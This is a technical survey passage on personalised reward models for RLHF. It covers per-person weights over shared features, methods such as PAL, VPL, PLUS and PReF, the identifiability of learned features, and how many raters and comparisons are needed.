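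Labelling each choice with the rater's identity turns one kind of hidden context into an input, but other kinds remain hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which labellers judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both halves. Rater labels would not fix this if the same people had judged both halves, because the labels would not show which criterion they were using.

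Their own remedy, which needs no labels, learns a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that some hidden context matters. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution cut the 25% to 13% in one version. This helps avoid answers that some people would strongly object to, but it can't show which answer Ben would prefer.

### Where the features come from

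In the example, the speed and distance features were given. In practice, someone has to write or learn the feature map φ, and researchers have done this in at least four ways.

The oldest way to build a feature map is to write the features by hand. In the driving simulator that Katz and colleagues used, the inputs are the position, heading and speed of the robot's car and the position of another car. One feature is −(v − 1)², where v is the speed of the robot's car as a fraction of its maximum. Another is the sine of the heading, which is 1 when the car faces along the road, 0 when it faces sideways and −1 when it faces backwards. The collision feature is −exp(−(7a² + 3b²)), where a and b are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the cars. It is close to 0 when the cars are far apart and falls to −1 when they coincide.

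Only the four feature weights are learned, so nobody else's data is needed. But engineers have to design the features, and they may choose the wrong formula. The speed feature, for example, is highest at full speed for everyone. No weight can represent a driver who is most comfortable at 80% of the maximum, since a positive weight favours full speed and a negative one favours standing still. When Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to add a feature for one driver, its value was highest when the car faced straight ahead and fell steeply on either side. Unlike the sine, it was not much lower when the car faced backwards than when it faced sideways.

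A language model can choose the features instead of engineers. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) start with a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers. They give GPT-4o the whole questionnaire, without anyone's choices, and ask it to list the main ways in which the answers differ. One of the resulting features is how humorous or playful an explanation is. A smaller language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The feature's value is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for a 3, 0.55 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 5 give a value of 3.65.

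In their experiments there were 20 features, and the only numbers learned from a person were the 20 weights. Because people pick one answer out of several, Thonet and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(h picks τk) = exp(r_h(τk)) / Σ_j exp(r_h(τj))

With two answers, this is the usual formula. Like hand-written features, the method needs no raters, and a person's choices can stay on their own device. However, the small model has to process each new answer once per feature. GPT-4o also generates the features before anyone has made a choice, so they may not match what people care about. The published tests provide little evidence of how well the features fit real people, because GPT-4o also made the simulated users' choices.

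The other two methods learn the features from raters' choices. Bose and colleagues begin with an existing reward model that converts a prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, before computing its score. They freeze this model, discard the score and learn a matrix A with d rows and 4,096 columns:

φ(τ) = A · e(τ)

where e(τ) is the embedding. A person's reward is then w_h · A · e(τ). Without A, each person would need 4,096 weights, far more than a few comparisons can determine. With A and, say, ten features, each person needs ten weights and everyone shares the 40,960 numbers in the matrix. Training is cheap because the large model never changes, but a linear map can only use information that is already in the embedding in a suitable form. Bose and colleagues describe two more flexible versions, one that replaces the matrix with a small neural network and another that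 also makes limited changes to the earlier layers.

Because each person's weights can't be negative, a single length feature can't represent both people who like long answers and people who dislike them. The model has to learn one feature that rises with length and another that falls.

Barreto and colleagues go furthest by training the whole network. They take Gemma, a language model with about two billion parameters, replace its final layer with one that has d outputs, and adjust all the model's parameters together with the raters' weights. The features can then respond to anything in the text that helps explain the choices. This takes much more computing power and a large set of labelled comparisons (the version of the dataset they used has about 61,000).

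The number of features, d, is an important choice. If d equals the number of raters, the network can give each rater a private feature with a weight of one, which amounts to training a separate reward model for each rater. Such features would fit the raters but be of little use for a new person. Barreto and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of the feature map or penalising its complexity.

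An experiment by Barreto and colleagues suggests that it matters to know which rater made each comparison while the features are being learned. They trained a reward model on pooled comparisons, then refitted only its final layer to each simulated user, using ten of that user's comparisons. The refitted models predicted the users' choices no better than the pooled model did. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters miss what people disagree about. However, ten comparisons is very little data for fitting a whole layer, which could also explain at least part of the result.

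### Why a weighted sum

The personal part does not have to be linear. A neural network could take in the trajectory and the person's numbers together and combine them in any way. Two theoretical papers from 2024, cited in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had already analysed the linear form, with shared features and personal weights. Barreto and colleagues give several reasons for choosing the linear form.

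The most practical benefit of sharing φ is that it makes adapting to a new person easy. Once φ is fixed, estimating Ben's weights is the same simple logistic regression as estimating Ana's. This is valuable when a new person has answered only a few questions, because a more complicated model would have more to learn from the same answers.

Anyone can also check whether the parts of a reward seem right. Ben's reward of 2.1 for the first recording, for example, consists of 0.6 for speed and 1.5 for distance. This helps more when the features come with descriptions in plain English, as Thonet and colleagues' do. A feature learned by a neural network is just a column of numbers, so somebody has to work out what it measures by looking at trajectories that score high and low on it.

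Adding a criterion that everyone has agreed on is straightforward as well. Barreto and colleagues mention safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. In the robot example, a developer could count the number of times the robot touches someone and give this feature a weight of −10 for every user:

r_h(τ) = w_h · φ(τ) − 10 × contacts(τ)

If the robot bumped into one person, Ana's reward for τ3 would drop from 6.5 to −3.5, and this 10-point penalty would be the same however much she liked speed. A large enough gain on other features could still outweigh the fixed penalty, so to rule out contact, the developer would need a strict rule or a limit on the personal part of the reward.

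Barreto and colleagues think the main advantage may be that each person doesn't need a newly trained policy. Some existing methods can produce behaviour for any weighted sum of known features once they have the weights.

The drawback is that φ must already capture any complicated pattern in people's preferences, because each person's weights can only scale the features and add them up. Barreto and colleagues accept this because developers have plenty of data and computing power before release, while each user supplies little of either.

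### Ideal points and groups

With a weighted sum, if Ben likes some of a feature, he likes more of it better still. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a different model in 1950, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closest to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply this idea to language models and image generators. In their first version, PAL-A,

r_h(τ) = −‖f(τ) − f(a_h)‖²

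where f is a neural network shared by everyone and a_h is the person's ideal point. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation a lower reward is better.) To avoid learning every ideal point from scratch, they assume that each one is a weighted average of K prototype points, also shared. A person is then described by K weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

This drops the assumption that more of a feature is always better or always worse. It is less of a departure from the linear form than it seems. Suppose Carla's ideal speed is 2 and nothing else matters to her. Her reward at speed s is −(s − 2)² = 4s − s² − 4. The final 4 is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels in comparisons. What remains is a weighted sum of two features, s and s², with weights 4 and −1. Someone whose ideal speed is 3 has weights 6 and −1. The same expansion works for any number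 of dimensions:

−‖f(τ) − f(a_h)‖² = 2 f(a_h) · f(τ) − ‖f(τ)‖² − ‖f(a_h)‖²

A linear model can therefore express ideal points if its features include f(τ) and the squared length ‖f(τ)‖². A neural network could learn such features without an engineer having to think of them.

PAL-B, the second version, lets the ideal depend on the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer to one question and a detailed answer to another. Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. Then

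r_h(x, y) = f(y) · Σ_k w_hk g_k(x)

where each g_k is a shared network that converts a prompt into a prototype ideal. Moving the weights to the front gives Σ_k w_hk (g_k(x) · f(y)), which is w_h · φ(x, y) with features φ_k = g_k(x) · f(y). As Bose and colleagues point out, PAL-B is thus a special case of the linear form. Each feature measures how well the answer matches one prototype's ideal for that prompt. The general form can also learn features in which the prompt and answer interact in more complicated ways.

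Both versions of PAL also relax the choice rule. Chen and colleagues allow any increasing curve that treats the two options symmetrically and gives equal options a probability of one half each. The curve may differ from person to person.

A simpler approach is to sort people into K groups and give each group its own reward function:

r_h(τ) = r_k(τ), where k is the group that h belongs to

Assigning each person to one of K groups, each with its own reward, doesn't allow for mixed tastes. In the linear form, the group rewards are the features, and each person has a weight of one on a single feature and zero on the rest. Placing a new person in one of eight equally likely groups could take as few as three answers, though it would take more if the person is inconsistent. But Carla, whose tastes are halfway between Ana's and Ben's, would have to join one of their groups and get a reward that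 doesn't suit her.

### Codes, adapters and written summaries

The remaining alternatives give up the requirement that everyone's reward be a combination of the same d functions. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, or VPL, describe a person by a latent code z_h, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning:

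r_h(τ) = R(τ, z_h), where z_h is drawn from q(z | h's past choices)

Both R and q are neural networks. The encoder q reads several of the person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over codes. R computes a reward from the trajectory and a code z. Since R need not be linear in z, a person whose code is halfway between Ana's and Ben's can have a reward very different from the average of theirs.

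The encoder also replaces the fitting step for a new person. It takes their choices as input and immediately returns a distribution, whose width indicates how much is still uncertain and helps decide what to ask next. But the encoder has to learn from the raters how choices reveal preferences. If a new person's choices are unlike anything in the training data, the code may be wrong, and nothing in the procedure corrects it by fitting that person's answers directly. Bose and colleagues blame this for VPL's limited improvement when they gave it more answers from each new person.

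Liu and colleagues personalise the inside of the reward model. They use low-rank adaptation, a common way to adjust a large neural network by adding a small correction to its parameters. For a parameter matrix Θ,

Θ_h = Θ_0 + B · W_h

where Θ_0 is the starting matrix, B is a narrow matrix with k columns that everyone shares, and W_h is a personal matrix with k rows. The shared B limits the directions in which the parameters can move, and W_h determines how far they move for each person.

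Giving each person an adapter W_h means they no longer share a feature map, since two people's networks can process the same trajectory differently from an early layer onwards. Each person also has many more numbers to estimate. If Θ has 4,096 columns and k is 8, W_h contains 32,768 numbers, compared with eight weights in a linear model with eight features. But when the correction is small, the change in a smooth network's reward is approximately a weighted sum of fixed quantities, one for each number in W_h, so the adapter behaves like a linear model with very many features.

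A person can also be described in words. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduce a method called PLUS, in which one language model reads a person's past conversations or choices and writes a short summary z_h of what they like. A reward model then reads the summary along with the answer:

r_h(τ) = R(τ, z_h), where z_h is a text

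The formula resembles VPL's, but the code is now a text summary that the person can read and edit. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the summariser to write more useful ones. A summary's score is log σ(r_h(τ⁺) − r_h(τ⁻)), where τ⁺ is the answer the person chose and τ⁻ the one they rejected. A summary scores −0.22 if it leads the reward model to give the person's actual choice a probability of 0.8, and −0.69 if the probability stays at 0.5. Without this training, summaries can focus on the topics of past conversations and leave out the kind of answer the person prefers.

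PLUS describes each user in a text summary rather than assuming that a fixed list of numbers can describe everyone. Nam and colleagues argue that vectors and linear weights make personalisation both less powerful and harder to interpret. One of their tests illustrates the loss of power. They train on simulated users who like to talk about either cats or dogs, then test on users who prefer rabbits or birds. Training on the first group would not push a feature map to include a feature for rabbits, but a summary can mention them, and the reward model can already interpret the word.

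The method also works without rater labels, which Nam and colleagues say most real datasets lack, partly for privacy reasons. But it needs some record of each person's earlier conversations or choices, which raises other privacy problems. Ben could read in his summary that he wants robots to keep their distance, and check that this is true. But the network that turns the summary into a reward isn't readable, so he couldn't see how much speed is worth giving up for another metre under the reward model. In the linear model, he could get this from the ratio of his two weights, which makes one unit of distance worth 7.5 units of speed.

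## Fitting the features and weights together, and what the fit leaves undetermined

Estimating Ana's weights was simple because the features were already known. A procedure that also has to learn the features must find both from the same choices. Suppose m raters make n comparisons each. Write τ_hi⁺ for the trajectory that rater h chose in comparison i, and τ_hi⁻ for the one they rejected. The joint log-likelihood is

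ℓ(φ, w_1, …, w_m) = Σ_h Σ_i log σ(w_h · (φ(τ_hi⁺) − φ(τ_hi⁻)))

The procedure looks for the feature map and the m weight vectors that make ℓ as large as possible. (The formula that Barreto and colleagues print has no σ inside the logarithm. This appears to be a slip, since the weighted difference can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm.)

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, maximise the same sum but limit the length of each weight vector. When raters supply different numbers of comparisons, researchers must also decide how much each rater counts. Bose and colleagues divide each rater's part of the sum by the number of comparisons that rater made, so every rater's average counts equally. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*,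 leave the sum undivided, so a rater with 200 comparisons counts ten times as much as one with 20.

Fitting the features and weights together requires knowing which rater made each choice. Without rater labels, every comparison would have to use the same weights w, so w · φ(τ) would be a single function of the trajectory. The d features could then represent nothing that a single feature couldn't, and the result would be a pooled reward model.

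Training updates Ana's weights using only her own comparisons, but it updates the shared features using everyone's. Each comparison pushes the chosen trajectory's features by (1 − σ(Δ)) · w_h, where Δ is the current reward difference, and pushes the rejected trajectory's features by the opposite amount. If Ana picks τ1, its features move in the direction of her weights, (1, 0.5). If Ben picks τ2, its features move in the direction of his, (0.2, 1.5). Because a neural network computes the features, each push also changes the features of similar trajectories.

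### Why the joint fit is harder than either half

With the features fixed, each rater's weights come from an ordinary logistic regression, whose log-likelihood has no false peaks. With the weights fixed, the features can be just as easy to find. If φ(τ) = A · e(τ), as in Bose and colleagues' simplest version, the reward difference is a weighted sum of the entries of A, so fitting A is a logistic regression too. (A deeper network gives no such guarantee.)

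The difficulty comes from multiplying two unknowns. With one rater, one feature and one comparison, the log-likelihood is log σ(w · f), where w is the rater's weight and f is the feature difference. Setting w = f = 1 gives the observed choice a probability of 0.73, and so does setting w = f = −1. Halfway between these solutions, w and f are both 0 and the probability drops to 0.5. This cannot happen in logistic regression, where a point halfway between two equally good solutions is at least as good as they are.

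These two solutions make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one the procedure finds. A bad starting point is a bigger problem. The updates to the weights are proportional to the feature differences, and the updates to the features are proportional to the weights, so if both start at zero, neither ever changes. Two features that start out identical, with identical weights for every rater, receive identical updates and stay identical. Random starting values avoid both problems, but different random values can lead to different results.

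Eldagla and colleagues measured this effect while tuning their method. Changing only the starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points either way, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by about 0.1 points. They therefore had to give every version the same starting values to compare penalties. They also scale the starting values so that the initial reward differences have a standard deviation of one, because training stalls if the first predictions are close to 0 or 1.

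### A starting point from the table of choices

Shenfeld and colleagues choose the starting values from the data. Their method, PReF, arranges the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of trajectories. If the table contained exact log odds instead of choices, it would look like this for the three recordings of the robot:

| | τ1 over τ2 | τ1 over τ3 | τ2 over τ3 |
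|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | −3.0 | −4.5 |
| Ben | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 0.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

Each entry is the dot product of a rater's weights and a pair's feature difference. Carla's row is the average of Ana's and Ben's. With two features, every other rater's row would also be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's.

A singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any table as a sum of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern has one number per row and one per column, and its contribution to a cell is the product of the row's number, the column's number and the pattern's strength. Keeping the d strongest patterns gives d numbers for each rater, to use as weights, and d numbers for each pair, to use as feature differences. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' datasets, with 84 simulated users and 100 pairs, eight patterns replace 8,400 cells with 1,472 numbers.

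The real table contains ones and zeros, and a one does not show whether the probability behind it was 0.55 or 0.99. PReF therefore uses the SVD only as a first guess:

1. Decompose the table and keep the d strongest patterns, splitting each pattern's strength evenly between the raters' numbers and the pairs' numbers.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce the pairs' numbers from the text of the prompts and answers, so that it can also compute features for new text.
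3. Adjust the network and the raters' weights together to maximise ℓ, minus a penalty on the squared length of each weight vector.

The researchers added the penalty because either the features or the weights tended to become very large, which hurt performance later on. Maximising likelihood alone doesn't prevent this, since doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction. Penalising only the weights doesn't settle the scale either, because the procedure could keep shrinking the weights and enlarging the features without lowering the likelihood, until the network's limits or the end of training stopped it. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalising the product of the features and the weights, which stays the same when one grows and the other shrinks by the same factor.

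To test these additions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained each version of the method ten times with different random seeds. Replacing the SVD with random starting values made performance much more variable, particularly for new users. Removing the penalty also made it more variable. The additions therefore make the fit more reliable, but Barreto and colleagues got a usable fit without them, using ordinary gradient descent starting from the parameters of a pretrained language model.

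### How many features, and who judges what

The SVD also suggests how many features, d, to use. On PRISM, a dataset of language-model conversations with 1,500 people from many countries, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the method 40 answers from each new user and varied d. Using more than six features brought little gain. The strengths of the patterns in the training table levelled off at about the same point, so a developer might be able to choose d by looking at those strengths before training.

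The choices in this experiment came from GPT-4o, which played PRISM's participants using their profiles, and 40 answers can't determine many weights. The result of six therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions human taste has. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, and their model needed at least 32 learned features to stay accurate when these users' tastes varied most.

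Shenfeld and colleagues simulated the choices because PRISM's real participants didn't judge the same pairs. They had GPT-4o play 50 people for each pair, which produced about 110,000 choices but filled only about 3% of the table. They describe the learning problem as ill-posed without overlap in the pairs people judge, and they call for a large dataset in which many real people judge the same answers.

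A table of feature values needs overlap between the pairs that different people judge. If only Ana judges a pair, her choice is evidence about her reward difference. Any feature values that give that difference fit equally well, and they can imply opposite choices for Ben. A network that computes features from the text reduces this problem, because Ben's choices on similar texts help determine this pair's features. This is why Bose and colleagues can let each rater judge different pairs.

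Even with a network, a good fit can be misleading if each user judges different pairs. Eldagla and colleagues considered generating a separate set of answers for each simulated user. Each user would then prefer the answers written to suit them, and a single reward shared by all users could fit these choices by detecting that an answer had been written to suit somebody, without capturing any personal taste. They avoided this by having all 60 simulated users judge pairs from the same pool of 1,200 answers.

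### Different features, identical predictions

Suppose the fit has succeeded and predicts every rater's choices perfectly. The features can still be different from the ones that generated the choices. Take any invertible d × d matrix R, replace the features φ with Rφ, and replace each person's weights w with R^−T w, where R^−T is the inverse of R, transposed. Every reward stays the same:

(R^−T w) · (Rφ) = wᵀ R^−1 R φ = w · φ

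For example, R could replace speed f1 and distance f2 with their sum and difference, (f1 + f2, f1 − f2). Ana's weights then become (0.75, 0.25). The new features of τ1 are (4, 2), so its reward is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, as before. Another choice of R uses Ana's and Ben's rewards as the two features:

| Features | φ(τ1) | φ(τ2) | Ana's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.5) |
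| Sum and difference | (4, 2) | (3, −1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.85, −0.65) |
| Ana's reward and Ben's reward | (3.5, 2.1) | (2, 3.2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

All three rows give Ana rewards of 3.5 and 2, and Ben rewards of 2.1 and 3.2, so no amount of comparison data can show which row describes them correctly. But someone who reads the features as people's criteria would draw a different conclusion from each row. With speed and distance as features, Ana and Ben like the same two things in different proportions. With the sum and difference, Ana likes feature 2 and Ben dislikes it. With the two rewards as features, they seem to be different types of people with no criterion in common.

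Under suitable conditions, this is the only ambiguity apart from constants. Suppose two fits give every rater the same choice probabilities. Their log odds must then agree, so w′_h · Δφ′ = w_h · Δφ for every rater and every pair, where Δφ is the pair's feature difference. Choose d raters and stack their weights as the rows of two matrices, W and W′. Then

W′Δφ′ = WΔφ, and so Δφ′ = (W′^−1 W) Δφ

The same matrix, R = W′^−1 W, converts one fit's features into the other's for every pair. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for a large family of neural networks that predict outcomes by multiplying two learned lists of numbers. In one of its examples, two networks trained on the same text learned two-dimensional features that looked different but matched closely after a linear transformation.

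The argument needs d raters whose weight vectors are linearly independent, because otherwise W has no inverse. With two features, Ana and Ben are enough, but Ana and someone with weights (2, 1) would not be, because both want the same mixture of speed and distance, and we could learn only the value of that mixture from their choices. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the raters' weights spread fairly evenly over all d dimensions. They also assume that the features have a fixed scale, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. Under these assumptions, they prove that the learned features approach the true ones, up to such a transformation, as the amount of data grows.

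With a single feature, R is a nonzero number, but its sign can matter a lot. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) fits one reward to the choices of several experts and gives each expert a trust number, which is negative for someone who consistently picks the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust numbers changes no prediction. The method starts by giving every expert the same positive trust number, so that a reliable majority pulls the reward toward the correct sign. If most of the experts were picking the worse option, the reward would presumably end up with the wrong sign.

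### What can be read from a fit

The fit does determine how likely each rater is to make each choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs that appear in the data, if some reward in the model can produce them. If none can, the fit finds the closest match on average, with frequently compared pairs counting more. The theorem covers rewards that depend on context, so it applies here if we treat the rater's identity as part of the context.

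Those probabilities determine each person's reward up to a constant. In Bose and colleagues' version, where φ(τ) = A · e(τ), a person's reward corresponds to the direction Aᵀw_h in the frozen embedding. Neither this direction nor the span of the features (the set of all rewards the model can give to anyone) depends on R. A developer can therefore ask how much Ana's reward rises when an answer gets longer, whether Ana and Ben disagree about a particular answer, and whether any weights could represent a certain taste.

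The data must also contain comparisons varied enough to determine the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that, with fixed features, two weight vectors predict the same choices exactly when their difference assigns equal reward to both options in every pair in the data. Suppose every pair trades two units of speed for one unit of distance, as τ1 and τ2 do. Ana's choices then determine only 2w1 − w2, which is 1.5. Weights of (0.75, 0), which imply that she doesn't care about distance, would fit as well as (1, 0.5).

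The fit doesn't determine individual learned features. Barreto and colleagues write that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use to express their preferences, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each one as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. The likelihood gives no reason to expect learned features to have such meanings. Eldagla and colleagues point out that measuring how closely a learned feature matches some concept could give any answer, depending on R. This problem doesn't affect hand-written features or the ones that Thonet and colleagues describe in words, because their meaning is fixed before the fit begins.

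There are better ways to look for interpretable axes. Shenfeld and colleagues compute the principal components of the features, the directions in which answers vary most, then show GPT-4 the answers at either end of each component and ask it for a name. The names, which included "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the attributes the researchers had given their simulated users. Rotating the features would not change these components, but stretching one feature would. Eldagla and colleagues instead look for the main ways in which people's rewards differ from one another, so their result is the same for every R.

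Naming an axis is another source of error. Eldagla and colleagues represent a concept such as fluency by having a language model write pairs of texts that differ in fluency, then taking the average difference between their embeddings. When two language models wrote texts for the same six concepts from identical prompts, the two directions for a concept had a cosine similarity of 0.67 on average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For repetition the similarity was −0.25, so the same axis could appear to favour repetition when compared with one model's direction and to penalise it when compared with the other's.

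Eldagla and colleagues built their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to report only quantities that don't depend on R. It splits each person's weights into a common part and a deviation:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

For Ana and Ben, w̄ could be (0.6, 1), with deviations of (0.4, −0.5) and (−0.4, 0.5). The penalties determine this split, because the likelihood stays the same if you add a vector to w̄ and subtract it from every deviation. With the settings the researchers report for their main analysis, the penalty on deviations is a thousand times the penalty on w̄, which makes the average deviation a thousandth of w̄. The population direction is therefore nearly the average of everyone's fitted weights.

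After training converged, ten random starts gave almost the same population direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Training on different subsets of the data gave a similarity of 0.86. Individual directions are harder to recover, even when the model is right. In simulations where each user had a known direction, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction.

### Positive and negative weights

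Bose and colleagues don't allow negative weights, which matters most when there is only one feature. Their weights must also sum to one, so everyone's weight is then 1 and everyone has the same reward. Allowing other positive weights would let people differ in how strongly they like the feature, but still wouldn't let anyone dislike it.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on their 60 simulated users, who each liked some properties of a text and disliked others. Users disagreed about 37% of the distinct pairs. With one feature, Bose and colleagues' method had a held-out accuracy of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, reached 0.89. Bose and colleagues' method also reached 0.89 with two features, presumably by learning a feature and its opposite. One signed feature could do this well only because most of the disagreement among these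 users lay along a single axis, which may not be true of real people.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one limits the model less when there are more features. If people's weights vary in two dimensions, a large enough triangle contains them all, and each person's reward is a weighted average of the rewards at its three corners. In general, d + 1 features with weights restricted in this way can represent the same people's rewards as d features with weights of either sign.

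In return, the restriction rules out many choices of R, because the new weights must also be non-negative and sum to one. Of the three descriptions of Ana and Ben in the table of features, only the one that uses their own rewards as features qualifies. This makes it more reasonable to read a feature as a type of person, but the choices still don't determine the types uniquely. They would also fit two more extreme types, with Ana a mixture of 75% of one and 25% of the other, and Ben the reverse. Researchers can't tell from comparisons whether Ana is a pure type or a mixture unless they assume that the data include some pure examples of each type.

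### Comparing one person's weights with another's

The length of a person's weight vector depends on the units of the features, so a longer vector doesn't necessarily mean stronger preferences. Ben's vector has a length of about 1.5 and Ana's has a length of 1.1. If the distance feature used units half as large, its values would double and everyone's weight on it would halve. Ben's length would then be 0.8 and Ana's 1.0.

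The sizes of their reward differences don't depend on the units. Over the three pairs of recordings, the root-mean-square difference is 3.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Ana's choices are therefore much more predictable on these pairs, although Ben's would be more predictable on pairs that differed mainly in distance. So an analyst has to choose a set of trajectories on which to compare two people.

Ana's predictable choices still don't show that she cares more, because we can't separate the size of a reward from the amount of noise using choices alone. Someone with Ana's values but three times as much noise would get fitted weights of about (0.33, 0.17), and so would someone with the same noise as Ana who cared only a third as much. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides on this family of models from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, points out that "not identifiable" does not mean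 "not existing". Here, the two people have different rewards and different amounts of noise, even though their fitted weights are the same.

*The Missing Coefficients* separates strength from consistency by convention. It requires each person's weights to sum to one and treats everything else as a temperature T, which is higher for less consistent people:

T = 1 / (sum of the fitted weights)

Ana's fitted weights sum to 1.5 and Ben's to 1.7, so their temperatures are 0.67 and 0.59, and Ana appears slightly less consistent. With the smaller unit of distance, the temperatures would be 0.80 and 1.05, and Ben would appear less consistent. The convention gives a unique answer once the features' units are fixed, but T measures consistency only if those units make people comparable.

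Economists have argued about the same problem in models of consumer and travel choices. In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) explain that differences in scale make a person's coefficients larger or smaller together. A careful rater would have larger weights on both speed and distance than a careless one, but so would a person who cares more about robots than others do. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose conclude that attempts to separate scale from differences in taste are misguided, though they accept that people differ in scale.

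The scale of Ana's weights matters when the system weighs her reward against something else, such as the fixed penalty of 10 points for touching a person. It doesn't matter when the system only has to choose the best trajectory for her, because multiplying all her rewards by a positive number leaves their order unchanged. Ana's reward for τ3, the faster trajectory, is 3 points higher than for τ1, so the penalty outweighs the extra speed. If she had the same values but answered so consistently that her fitted weights were four times as large, the gap would be 12 points, and the system would choose τ3 even if the robot touches a person along the way.

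Adding people's rewards raises the same difficulty. If one robot has to serve both Ana and Ben, their total reward is 3.5 + 2.1 = 5.6 for τ1 and 2 + 3.2 = 5.2 for τ2, so the robot should behave as in τ1. If Ben then takes more care and halves his errors, his fitted weights double. The totals become 7.7 and 8.4, so τ2 now has the higher total, although neither person has changed their mind. The population direction has the same bias, because consistent raters have longer weight vectors, which affect the average more. Someone who understood this could gain influence by answering as if every preference were overwhelming. Park and colleagues discuss a similar problem on rating sites, where users give extreme scores to move the average.

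Rescaling everyone's reward to the same spread would remove this advantage, but it would also remove real differences in how much people have at stake. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of college advice, rescaling could make the majority's loss of 1 point and the minority's gain of 20 points each count as 1 point. The total would then favour leaving out the Pell Grant.

Telling strength from consistency requires a different kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of single answers against two fixed standards. Suppose an answer's perceived value varies normally around its reward r with standard deviation s, and the standards are at 1 and 3. If the answer passes the higher standard 50% of the time, r must be 3. If it also passes the lower one 84% of the time, s must be 2, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point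 one standard deviation below its mean. The paper proves that two such standards are enough to determine both the reward and the noise for every answer. To compare Ana with Ben this way, the standards would have to mean the same to both of them, and a phrase such as "good enough to use" might not.

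## How many people and how many comparisons are needed

Suppose a company has the budget for 10,000 comparisons. It could ask 100 raters to judge 100 pairs each, or 10,000 raters to judge one pair each. A theoretical analysis by Barreto and colleagues favours more raters, because how closely a predictor's performance on the raters matches its performance in the whole population depends mostly on how many raters there are. Park and colleagues' analysis favours more comparisons per rater, because it considers how well the method serves each individual, which depends on how many comparisons that person has made.

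### How far a sample of raters can mislead

Take a predictor that somebody fixed before collecting any data. Given a person and a pair of trajectories, it outputs the probability of each choice. Its loss on a comparison is high if it gave a low probability to what the person actually chose. The company can measure the average loss on its raters, but it wants to know the average over everyone it will serve. Proposition 1 of Barreto and colleagues limits the difference between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

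|population loss − sample loss| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of people's average losses. It is large if the predictor fits most people well but some badly.

The proof first averages each rater's n losses into one number. Comparisons by the same rater are related, but the m averages are independent because the raters are a random sample. Each average has variance V_within/n + V_between. Asking each rater more questions shrinks only the first term, because lucky and unlucky predictions even out but the predictor still fits some raters worse than others. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far the mean of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, then gives the bound.

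With δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01, the company's options look like this:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Variance of a rater's average | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0140 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues cap the logarithm and divide by the cap, so these losses range from 0 to 1. If the cap were 5, a predictor that always answered "50%" would score 0.14, so an uncertainty of 0.043 is substantial.

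For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting as many raters as there are comparisons, though they acknowledge that this may not be feasible. The raters also have to be a random sample of the people the system will serve. In simulations where the raters' mix of tastes differed from the users', both the personal and the pooled model became less accurate, but the pooled model's accuracy fell much more.

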